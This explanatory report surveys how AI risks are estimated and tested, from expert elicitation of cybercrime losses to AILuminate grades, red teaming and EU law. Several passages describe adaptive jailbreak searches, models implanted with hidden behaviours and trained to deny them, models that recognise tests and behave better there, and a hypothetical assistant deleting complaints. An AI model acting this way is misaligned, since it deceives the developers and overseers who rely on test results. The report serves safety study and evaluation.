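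Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that extra detail can make an event seem more likely. In their experiment, one group estimated the probability of a deadly flood somewhere in North America, and another estimated the probability of a California earthquake causing a deadly flood. The second group gave higher estimates, although the first event includes the second and so can't be less likely. Underwriters who have just read about the gloves and the winter morning could make the same mistake. Carpenter and colleagues count richer detail as a benefit because it reduces the scatter in loss estimates, but they don't model any effect on how likely the story seems.

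### Exaggerated fears

Underwriters might overestimate the probability of a harm because they are too frightened. Carpenter and colleagues consider a "red line event", one whose expected loss is high enough for a regulator to ban or delay an AI system. Suppose the red line is $500 million a year and a scenario has losses of $500 billion. The scenario crosses the line if the underwriters expect it more than once in 1,000 years. They could not determine from any record whether the right figure is once in 1,000 years or once in 10,000.

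If the writers and the underwriters are both anxious, the exercise can cause a false alarm that an analyst would have avoided by ignoring the exercise. Carpenter and colleagues find this more likely in the early rounds, when one extreme estimate carries more weight.

They are more hopeful about anxious writers and calm underwriters. The writers can imagine any scenario, because the underwriters decide how seriously to take it. For this to work, the underwriters must become more sceptical as the imagined loss grows. Suppose the writers raise the loss a hundredfold, from $5 billion to $500 billion. If the underwriters cut the annual frequency from 0.02 to 0.0002, the expected loss stays at $100 million a year. If they cut it only to 0.002, the expected loss rises to $1 billion a year.

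Separating the two groups is sensible, because people who have spent months on a scenario are poor judges of whether it will happen. But the underwriters may be wrong too. They have spent their careers pricing losses that do happen, and they may dismiss this one because of the same lack of precedent that made the exercise necessary. Carpenter and colleagues also worry that an analyst who has estimated the risk of 50 scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate the risk from events nobody has imagined. They warn regulators against imposing the strictest possible rules merely because someone has written a scenario in which the world ends.

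Publishing the scenarios can also do harm. Terrorists can read them, and a misaligned AI system, meaning one whose aims conflict with those of its developers, might learn which harmful actions people were watching for and choose others. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, though outsiders would then find it harder to correct those scenarios.

### Asking experts for numbers

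*Dark Speculation* says little about how the underwriters would estimate a frequency. They could use structured expert elicitation, in which specialists give separate estimates, discuss their reasons and then revise. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert elicitation to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites this precedent and argues that early models of AI risk will have to rely heavily on the method because they have little history to draw on.

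In December 2025, Murray and colleagues used it for nine models of cybercrime in a project of the research organisation SaferAI. The attackers in the models range from amateurs who send phishing emails to state agencies that steal secrets. For each model, they first estimated the annual losses without AI from police and government data, security companies' reports and past cases. They then asked how AI would change each part of the calculation, from the number of attackers to the damage.

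Nine of the 43 human experts approached agreed to answer these questions for ransomware attacks on small businesses. They had to imagine an AI system that could solve a particular test task but no harder one, and estimate, for example, how many gangs would then attack small businesses. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of task difficulty, making 50 estimates in all. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's level of confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their disagreements online, led by skilled forecasters, and gave a second set of estimates.

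The ranges matter as much as the best guesses. Suppose an expert thinks that 20 gangs is the most likely number, but that it could be as low as 10 or as high as 120. For quantities like this, Murray and colleagues use a distribution with the following average:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6 = (10 + 80 + 120) / 6 = 35

The average is well above the best guess because the number could turn out much higher than 20 but not much lower.

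A Monte Carlo simulation combines the ranges. It draws a random value for each quantity, calculates a year's losses and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible losses. Each run takes all its values from the same expert, because an expert who expects many attacks may also expect expensive ones. Suppose one expert predicts 100 successful attacks a year at $1 million each, and another predicts 400 at $4 million each. Their totals are $100 million and $1.6 billion, an average of $850 million. If the simulation also combined each expert's number of attacks with the other's cost, the average would fall to $625 million and the experts would seem to agree more than they do.

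The quantities are connected in a Bayesian network, the kind of diagram that Touzet and colleagues recommend for linked events. The network starts with an AI model's results on the two cybersecurity benchmarks, one with 40 hacking puzzles and the other with 40 real software flaws. The number of attackers, the damage and the chance of success at each step of an attack all depend on these results, and the chance at each step also depends on the attacker having completed the step before. An analyst can enter the results of the best AI systems in October 2025, which solved 55% of the puzzles and 12.5% of the real flaws, or a perfect score, and see how the estimated losses change.

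### Simulated experts and real ones

The human study covered one scenario and took weeks or months of experts' time. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, to answer as five different security experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

Murray and colleagues could compare human and simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, where they used both. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the quantities together compounds these differences, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated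 experts may have underestimated the total risk.

The human experts' estimates also had problems. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wider range. Some experts did this consistently and others hardly at all, with the correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their range varying from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate for a world without AI, apparently having ignored that estimate. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

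In two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI lowered the estimated risk. The simulated experts said this was because AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Murray and colleagues found a second cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates had. In the example of the 20 gangs, narrowing the range from 10–120 to 15–30 would cut the average from 35 to 21 without changing the best guess. Part of the apparent fall in risk may therefore come from how the AI model simulating the experts set its ranges.

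The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs. This is plausible, since AI models write good emails. But neither benchmark tests how well a model can deceive people, so the simulated experts had to infer that from how well it can hack. This makes the phishing estimate one of the weaker ones.

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. Both assumptions tend to raise the estimate of losses. They also ask for uncertainty about average losses instead of modelling the rare, enormous ones separately, which could lower it. They suggest that future versions could include the chance that an attacker gets past a model's safeguards. If that chance were 40%, and attackers gained nothing from AI when they failed, the estimated increase in losses would fall by 60%.

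A more basic limit is that the method adjusts an existing estimate. If 50 gangs already carry out an attack, experts can consider whether AI would turn 50 into 100. If nobody does, the starting number is zero, and doubling zero gives zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking a uranium-processing plant. Experts would have to estimate the absolute number of attackers from scratch, which is harder. For entirely new kinds of attack, they say, analysts need another method. Their models are therefore more useful for assessing familiar crimes committed with new tools than unprecedented harms, for which analysts face something like the Atlanta exercise and its unknown λ.

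### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They consider three ways to justify such an estimate. An insurer can justify the probability of a house fire by counting fires in similar houses, but there are no similar cases to count for extinction by AI. Physicists can calculate some probabilities from a well-tested theory, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which can look more rigorous than it is when written as a percentage.

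Forecasters can earn trust by making many forecasts and being right about as often as they say they will be. This hardly works for rare disasters, because even 100 forecasts can't reliably expose a tenfold error. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 0.1% chance. If the true chance of each were 1%, there would still be a 37% chance that none happened. Narayanan and Kapoor also object on democratic grounds, arguing that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that an expert's hunch doesn't meet that standard.

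Their argument is strongest for the harm they wrote about. It applies less well to ransomware, where police and insurers have records of thousands of attacks and the open question is how much AI adds. The Atlanta bomb falls between the two, since bombs and radioactive contamination have both occurred, though not in that combination.

One reply is to give ranges. An estimate for λ might be "between 0.002 and 0.2", and the width of that range shows a regulator how uncertain the value is. Murray and colleagues add that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "serious" may not discover that one expects ten attackers and the other 1,000. But if the estimates behind a range share a bias, the true value may lie outside it.

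Numbers that are too uncertain to use directly may still be good enough for comparing safeguards. Suppose one safeguard would halve the number of $5 billion attacks, and another that costs the same would cut the damage from each attack by 30%. The first is better whether λ, the yearly rate of attacks, is 0.002 or 0.2, because changing λ changes both benefits in the same proportion. Murray and colleagues consider such comparisons more defensible than relying on their totals. Comparisons work less well across different harms. Suppose the same money could instead prevent $60 million a year in ordinary ransomware losses. That would be better than halving the attacks if λ is 0.02, when halving them saves $50 million a year, but worse if λ is 0.2, when it saves $500 million.

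A regulator can also use a decision rule that doesn't need a precise probability. Suppose the safeguard that halves the attacks costs $20 million a year. It pays for itself if λ is above 0.008, or one attack in 125 years, so the regulator only has to judge whether λ is above that threshold. If that is too hard, the regulator can compare how bad a mistake each choice could turn out to be.

| If the true λ is | Cost of wrongly buying the safeguard | Cost of wrongly going without it |
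|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | $15 million a year | None |
| 0.02 | None | $30 million a year |
| 0.2 | None | $480 million a year |

Decision theorists call this approach minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst mistake is smallest. Here, that option is buying the safeguard. Somebody still has to judge what range of λ is plausible. If the highest plausible λ were 0.01, going without the safeguard would cost at most $5 million a year, and the rule would favour doing without it. Critics who distrust a probability of 0.02 may distrust an upper limit of 0.2 just as much.

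Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine estimates of likelihood with fixed requirements for events that society considers unacceptable. For example, a regulator can require a reactor to stay safe after any one pump fails, however rarely pumps fail. Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for AI, but developers can't yet offer strong guarantees about behaviour that a model learns in training. Limits on access are easier to guarantee. A company can verify that its email assistant has no connection to the payment system without knowing how likely the assistant is to misuse one. This guarantee covers only the company's own system, not what others connect to the same model.

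## What do safety tests cover, and how can they find unexpected behaviour?

Murray and colleagues' estimates of cybercrime depend on AI models' scores on two tests, and developers use similar scores to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold. A score measures only the behaviour that the test's designers chose to look for. Developers need other methods to find anything else, and those methods are harder to repeat and score.

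### A chatbot and its user

Test designers have to say what a system is for before they can choose what to test. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that builds standard tests for AI, started with a narrow use. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) assumed that a typical, malicious or vulnerable adult was chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. The researchers named 13 categories of hazard and wrote tests for seven, using templates to produce 43,090 prompts. They warned readers not to judge any real system by the results.

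The full version, AILuminate v1.0, covers 12 categories. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, sort them into three groups:

- physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons
- nonphysical hazards: nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy
- contextual hazards: sexual content and specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice

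A contextual hazard is harmful in some products and acceptable in others. A company making a children's app would test for sexual content, while a publisher of adult fiction might not.

The benchmark has 24,000 prompts, split evenly between a practice set for developers and an official set that MLCommons keeps secret so that nobody can train a model to pass it. Each set has 1,000 prompts per category. Some are written in the voice of a naive user who asks directly for something harmful, and others in the voice of a user who knows a little about safeguards and offers a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

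### From answers to a grade

Several AI models judge the answers together, following written rules about what counts as a violation. For example, the rules allow a character in a story to plan a bank robbery, but don't allow the chatbot to encourage one. MLCommons adapted some of these judges using answers labelled by majority vote among three people. MLCommons doesn't reveal which models it uses, because a developer could otherwise use them to filter its own model's answers and get a perfect score even if that model isn't perfectly safe.

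The grade depends mainly on a comparison:

relative ratio = share of answers that violate the rules ÷ share for the reference system

MLCommons sets the reference by taking the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights, then using the worse of their scores. Suppose the reference has 120 violating answers to the 12,000 official prompts, or 1%.

| Grade | Rule | Violating answers in this example |
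|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of answers | 0–12 |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference share | 13–60 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference share | 61–179 |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times | 180–359 |
| Poor | At least 3 times | 360 or more |

Only the top grade has a fixed standard. If better small models appear and the reference falls to 60 violations, a chatbot with 100 will drop from Good to Fair even though it hasn't changed.

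Ghosh and colleagues tuned the judges to miss as few violations as possible, so the judges wrongly flag many harmless answers. Ghosh and colleagues expect this to affect the grades much less than the violation counts, since the judges treat the reference system in the same way. False alarms can still hide a difference between two models. Suppose the reference system really gives 24 violating answers and a chatbot gives 60, which is 2.5 times as many and should be graded Fair. If the judges also flag 1% of harmless answers, they add about 120 to each count. The totals become 144 and 179, the ratio falls to about 1.2, and the chatbot is graded Good.

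### What a good grade leaves out

Each official prompt starts a new conversation and gets one answer, so the grade does not measure harm that builds up over a long exchange. It also does not cover bias, which Ghosh and colleagues left for later work, or what a model does with tools. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes a standard for testing agents (AI systems that act through tools) as work in progress.

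The rule for specialised advice is especially easy to misread because the judges check whether an answer contains a disclaimer, not whether it is accurate. If a chatbot told the hospital's junior doctor to give ten times the correct dose but also suggested consulting a professional, its answer would pass.

A good grade also doesn't show that a model can resist a determined attacker. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several frontier models were rated Good or Very Good in ordinary use, but safety fell in every model tested when the prompts included jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safeguards. MLCommons tested 39 models this way, and all of them did worse under attack than in the ordinary test.

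MLCommons has extended the benchmark slowly. It added French in v1.1 in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). In June 2026, MLCommons still described its main safety benchmark as v1.0, with results for English and French, and its jailbreak benchmark was still a v0.5 draft. No system had earned an Excellent rating on v1.0 or in the draft's results, according to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*.

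### What 210 benchmarks test

Like most safety benchmarks, AILuminate tests hazards that are already widely recognised. Yu and colleagues sorted 210 safety benchmarks using the known/unknown matrix and found that 170 (81%) test known knowns, such as toxic text in response to set prompts. Another 33 (16%) test known unknowns, such as new ways past a safeguard. Only five test unknown knowns, which are risks that other fields have documented but safety testers overlook, and two test for unknown unknowns.

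A developer that relied only on published benchmarks would be checking mostly for familiar failures. These counts don't measure how much effort the whole field puts into discovery, though, because a benchmark is a repeatable test and a review of benchmarks will contain few open-ended searches. Yu and colleagues also sorted the benchmarks by hand, and they advise readers to treat the exact numbers as indicative.

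The review also found weaknesses in how benchmarks test familiar risks. Of the 210 benchmarks, 186 use a fixed set of data and 143 test only isolated exchanges. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those include a principled reason for their scale. Only 72 include a statement of what they fail to measure, although adding one would take little more than a paragraph.

Designers can also add hazards to the list. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide risks into 94 types, including self-replication and loss of human control. Most of the 22 models they tested did well on long-established hazards such as hate speech, but worse on newer ones such as risky autonomous behaviour. They suggest that developers have had longer to train models against the older hazards. That is plausible, but the lower scores may also partly reflect harder tests.

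Even a list of 94 types contains only risks that somebody has already thought of.

### Adjusting failure rates for real use

A benchmark with 1,000 prompts per category treats every category as equally common. Yu and colleagues propose to correct for this by multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make such requests:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The paper's example is Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The model's refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the prevalence comes from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot interactions. The table below restates the paper's figures per million queries and repeats the calculation.

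| Category | Refusal rate | Requests per million | Unrefused, as published | Unrefused, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 10 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 70 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 11,500 | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 1,200 | 9,000 |

The last two published results don't match the formula. The figure for violence must be wrong because it is larger than the number of violent requests. The formula gives frequencies of about 0.0015 for violence and 0.0090 for sexual content. In an appendix, Yu and colleagues give the two refusal rates the other way round, which gives 0.0012 for violence and 0.0115 for sexual content, so they probably swapped some entries in the main table by accident. Whichever rates are correct, unrefused sexual requests are six to ten times as common as violent ones, the opposite of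 what the published table suggests.

The correction can change a developer's priorities. The model refuses violent and sexual requests at similar rates, but a small improvement on sexual content would affect far more conversations. Violent requests may still be the more serious problem, since one successful request for help with a bombing could do more harm than thousands of explicit stories. Answering a request also isn't always harmful, because a model can respond to a question about self-harm kindly and safely.

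A model's potential harm also depends on how many people use it. In scenarios about suicide attempts that cause injury, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. They estimated the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol at about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, largely because they assumed that far more American teenagers use ChatGPT.

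Yu and colleagues also estimate one yearly loss in dollars. Their hypothetical platform receives 3.65 million queries a year, 1% of which are attempts to make the model reproduce copyrighted work. At a failure rate of 0.6%, about 219 of these attempts succeed. If 0.2% of those lead to a lawsuit or payment, the platform can expect 0.44 cases a year. At $31,591 per case, the expected loss is about $14,000 a year, which they round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000.

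This estimate is probably too low even on Yu and colleagues' assumptions. The $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to the few enormous awards, but an expected loss requires an ordinary average. If the awards follow a log-normal curve with the spread they report, the ordinary average is about 13 times higher, and the platform's expected loss is closer to $180,000. The 1% is also an assumed figure, because nobody has measured how many jailbreaks involve copyright. Yu and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration, not a prediction.

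The adjustment can be misleading for unprecedented harms. If nobody in WildChat asked for help with a particular kind of attack, its measured prevalence is zero, so its calibrated frequency is also zero, even if the model would readily help.

### A new example or a new kind?

A new finding from a safety test may be another example of a listed failure or a kind of failure nobody had listed. Suppose a company's email assistant has a rule against paying unverified invoices. If a tester finds a new wording that gets it to pay, that is another example of a known failure, and the company can improve its existing control. If the assistant starts deleting complaints to make the inbox look tidy, the company needs a new entry in its hazard register, with its own causes, controls and owner.

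Automated searches are very good at finding new examples. Ghosh and colleagues describe early work by the company PRISM Eval, whose software repeatedly adjusts its prompts in response to a model's answers. The prompts' success rate could rise from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. Techniques that worked against one model often worked less well against another, so a fixed list of prompts can miss weaknesses particular to a new model. But the software looks only for harmful behaviour that someone has specified, so it wouldn't report the deleted complaints.

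### Experts without a script

In open-ended red teaming, a developer asks people to find problems in a model without telling them which ones to look for. A pharmacist might notice that the model confuses two drugs with similar names, while a fraud investigator might see how to use the same model to fake a tenant's references. The testers record what they did and what happened, and the developer tries to reproduce each problem and turn it into a repeatable test.

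Specialists notice things that other testers miss. For AILuminate, MLCommons asked psychiatrists at Stanford to review answers about suicide and self-harm, because ordinary raters may not recognise that some are unacceptable. An Indian organisation, Tattle Civic Tech, worked with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers to write 1,000 Hindi prompts about hate and 1,000 about sex-related crimes. Both groups worked within categories that MLCommons had already chosen, so these projects improve coverage of known hazards. An open-ended exercise would let the same psychiatrists follow up odd behaviour unrelated to self-harm.

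Developers can get a rough idea of what red teams have missed by using two that don't talk to each other. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way. Suppose one team finds 20 kinds of failure and the other finds 15, with five in common. The second team has found a quarter of the first team's failures, so if that is typical, the 15 it found are about a quarter of the total:

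estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60

The two teams have found 30 failures between them, so about 30 more may remain. This estimate assumes that all failures are equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. Both teams will probably find the obvious failures, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If both teams consist of young English-speaking programmers, neither may think of a failure that affects an elderly patient whose daughter translates for her.

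### Tests written by models

Testers can also have a language model write the tests, so they can try far more ideas than people could write by hand. Yu and colleagues name two rare cases of testing that looks for unknown unknowns. In one, Ethan Perez and colleagues used model-written tests. The other, LLMArena, has models interact with each other. Together, the two revealed behaviours including herding, in which models follow one another, and inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse than smaller ones.

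Inverse scaling shows how a large set of tests can reveal a new kind of problem. A tester who asks a few questions about politics may see nothing unusual, because each answer can look fine on its own. With thousands of questions and models of several sizes, the tester may see that larger models agree more often with whatever view the user has expressed.

More tests don't necessarily mean more variety. For *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a model write questions meant to extract directions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. It generated 100,000 questions for each, or 1.9 million in total, compared with 24,000 prompts in AILuminate. But they gave the model only one instruction per substance, so each set of questions explores one known danger in great detail. Testing a twentieth substance would require another instruction.

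If testers use an ordinary model to write the tests, it may refuse to write the most dangerous questions, or it may write weak ones. The model being tested will then look safer than it is. Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without the usual refusals.

### Agents that audit other models

An auditing agent can follow up on what it finds. To test the email assistant, it might invent a company with a full inbox, play an impatient manager, simulate the payment system and change its approach after each reply. It then reports anything suspicious for a person to check.

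*ANCHOR* (2026) introduces an agent of this kind and describes several from 2025. Marks and colleagues built agents that look for deception and hidden goals, and used them to test Claude Opus 4 before its release. Petri, by Fronsdal and colleagues, generates scenarios and simulates tools to test a researcher's idea. Bloom, by Gupta and colleagues, tests one chosen behaviour in more depth.

An agent that starts from a researcher's idea mostly looks for known unknowns. It can also reveal behaviour nobody was looking for, but only if it recognises that behaviour as strange and reports it. *ANCHOR* adds that existing auditors often refuse to play a malicious user or fail to draw out harmful behaviour, which makes estimates of catastrophic risk too optimistic. The paper's agent plays users who want to cause serious harm, in tests based on real cases.

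To test an auditor, researchers need models whose faults they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country. They trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked. Their auditing agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools, and the most effective tools used other models to generate a wide variety of prompts. The difficulty of auditing depended heavily on how the behaviour had been implanted. Models that had learned it from specially written documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and further training not to confess made auditing harder.

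This matters for how much a clean report should reassure a developer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden fault, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds 70% of such faults, a clean report lowers the chance to about 3%:

(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3%

If it finds only 20%, the chance falls to 8%. The developer doesn't know which figure applies, because a fault that arises by accident in training may be easier or harder to find than one researchers implanted.

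### From a thousand tests to a million uses

Even when testers know which behaviour they are looking for, it may be too rare to appear in a test. If a model answers 1,000 test questions without a dangerous answer, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, a model answering a million similar questions a day would give about 3,000 dangerous answers daily.

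Jones and colleagues get more information from each question by measuring how close the model comes to failing. A model may refuse a question 99,999 times in 100,000 and answer it once. They call the chance of the unwanted answer the question's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by asking the same question many times. They can also calculate how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful sentence. This takes much less computation but is a weaker guide to whether a real answer would be useful to a criminal.

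The method then looks only at the worst questions. In a set of 1,000, the tenth-worst shows roughly how bad the worst of 100 would be, and the worst shows what to expect from 1,000. Jones and colleagues found that these extremes tend to follow a pattern:

−log p = C × n^(−k)

Here n is the number of questions, p is the elicitation probability to expect from the worst of them, and C and k are constants the testers fit to the ten worst questions in the test. For example, suppose the worst of 100 questions has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, so −log p is 6 in base 10. If k is about 0.097, −log p falls by a fifth each time n grows tenfold.

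| Questions | −log p | Chance that the worst question gets a dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (test) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (test) | 4.8 | 1 in 63,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.84 | 1 in 6,900 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 1 in 1,200 |

The testers might never have seen a dangerous answer in ordinary testing, but the forecast gives them reason to expect much riskier questions as more people use the model.

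Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on two Claude models and the corresponding base models, which hadn't yet been trained to act as assistants. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in one comparison that used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, because some forecasts were much further off. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to the results for all the questions instead of just the worst ones, was off by an average factor of about 250.

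Underestimating a model's risk can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. Jones and colleagues' method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time. The forecast rests on only ten questions, so a different test set could have given a noticeably different answer.

Like the Good-Turing estimate, this method needs test questions that come from the same source as real ones. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt, but PRISM Eval's experiment shows how quickly adapting can help them. Developers must also define a behaviour before they can measure its probability, so they can use the method to predict that a known failure will appear at scale, but not to discover an unexpected one like the deleted complaints.

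### Models that recognise a test

Safety testing also depends on models behaving the same way in tests as they do in use. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

Running more of the same tests won't solve this. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests without a failure, but the model recognises 900 of them and behaves especially well in those. Only the other 100 measure its ordinary behaviour, so the statistical upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 3%. The developer can't calculate the higher limit without knowing how many tests the model recognised. Jones and colleagues' forecasts have the same problem, because a curve fitted to unusually good behaviour will predict more of it.

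A model that recognises a test may have a hidden aim, or it may only have learned that questions in a certain format call for extra caution. Either way, the test result misleads the developer. Developers can make tests more like real work and compare a model's test results with its behaviour after release.

### Watching real use

After release, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can check conversations for known problems, investigate complaints and look for unfamiliar patterns. This monitoring doesn't depend on testers guessing how people will use the model.

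Yu and colleagues report that 9,845 of the 1,039,785 interactions in WildChat, or about 1%, contained well-known jailbreak patterns. This count measures how often people try familiar methods, but it doesn't include methods that nobody has catalogued. WildChat users may also differ from users of other chatbots.

Rare dangers are difficult to pick out even when the developer knows what they look like. Suppose a model has ten million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations. It will flag 95 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its warnings will be correct. A second check can remove many of the false alarms, but it costs money, and people may not want strangers reading their conversations.

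Analysts can find new kinds of misuse by grouping conversations according to what people seem to be doing, rather than searching for forbidden topics. Yu and colleagues recommend this because a conventional label such as "violent wrongdoing" can cover both a person planning an attack and another writing a role-play. Grouping might have exposed the romance scammers from the earlier example, who used a model to write in languages they didn't speak. Each affectionate message would look harmless by itself, but an analyst might notice 50 accounts sending nearly identical messages in a dozen languages.

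Monitoring can only start once people are using the model, so somebody may already have lost their savings by the time an analyst notices a pattern. It also doesn't cover downloaded copies of open-weight models. Some harms can't be seen in the conversation at all. If a model omits an allergy from a discharge letter, the developer sees a well-written letter and a doctor's approval, while the patient's later reaction appears only in another clinic's records.

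## How do developers and regulators combine the two analyses?

The developer of the model behind the letter tool and the hospital that uses the tool each see only part of what happens, so neither can do the analysis alone. European law divides the work in roughly the same way, between companies that train general-purpose models and companies that sell AI for a particular use.

### Two sets of duties in EU law

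Article 9 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as software that decides which emergency patients to treat first. The company that sells such a system must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use it for its intended purpose. It must also estimate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A junior doctor who asks a letter-writing tool for a drug dose fits this definition.

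The rest of the article resembles the hospital's procedure. The company removes risks through design where it can, controls the ones it can't remove and tells users about them. It must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, for each hazard and overall, and choose the measures and limits for its tests beforehand. It must also assess other risks that come to light after sale. But Article 9 covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through design or information, so it probably wouldn't cover a gradual loss of skill among a country's doctors.

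These duties apply only if the system counts as high-risk. A tool that drafts letters might not qualify, unless the law treats it as a medical device that needs outside assessment. A supplier could try to avoid Article 9 by describing the tool as clerical software. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may game such categories to reduce their regulatory burden.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and doesn't mention an intended purpose. Systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the most advanced capabilities and can spread through the many products built on a model. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model, test it as an attacker would, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from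 theft.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which appeared in July 2025, turns these duties into a procedure. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also compile a list of other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They draw on research, expert interviews, what they know about similar models, and past incidents and near misses. They then decide which of these risks are systemic and write scenarios for those. Their evaluations must include open-ended testing, so they can't rely only on tests for harms they have already listed.

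The Code requires developers to assess a fixed list of risks and search for others, but the developer decides whether a risk it finds is systemic. It could conclude that a new harm is too small or too slow to count.

| | Article 9 | Article 55 and the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Starts from | Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | What the model can do, tends to do and has access to |
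| Looks for surprises through | Monitoring after sale | A wider search for risks, open-ended testing, monitoring and incident reports |
| Applies from | 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties were due to apply from the same day, but an amending law postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). So the EU has put the more speculative analysis into force first. A hospital that buys a letter-writing tool in 2026 may be using a model whose developer must already assess weapons and cyberattack risks, while the tool's supplier does not yet have to list the ways a letter could hurt a patient,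 as Article 9 will require.

### Three developers' frameworks

The largest developers wrote their own safety frameworks before the law required them. These policies describe which severe risks a company tracks and what it will do when a model reaches a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories", which lead to required safeguards. It also has research categories, which OpenAI studies but doesn't yet treat the same way. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

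| | Main risks tracked | How a new risk gets in | What moves a model past a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | It must meet five criteria. Some that don't become research categories. | Test results and expert judgement |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research | Anthropic can investigate a capability before giving it a threshold, as it did with cyberattacks | Tests for each threshold and, since 2026, regular Risk Reports |
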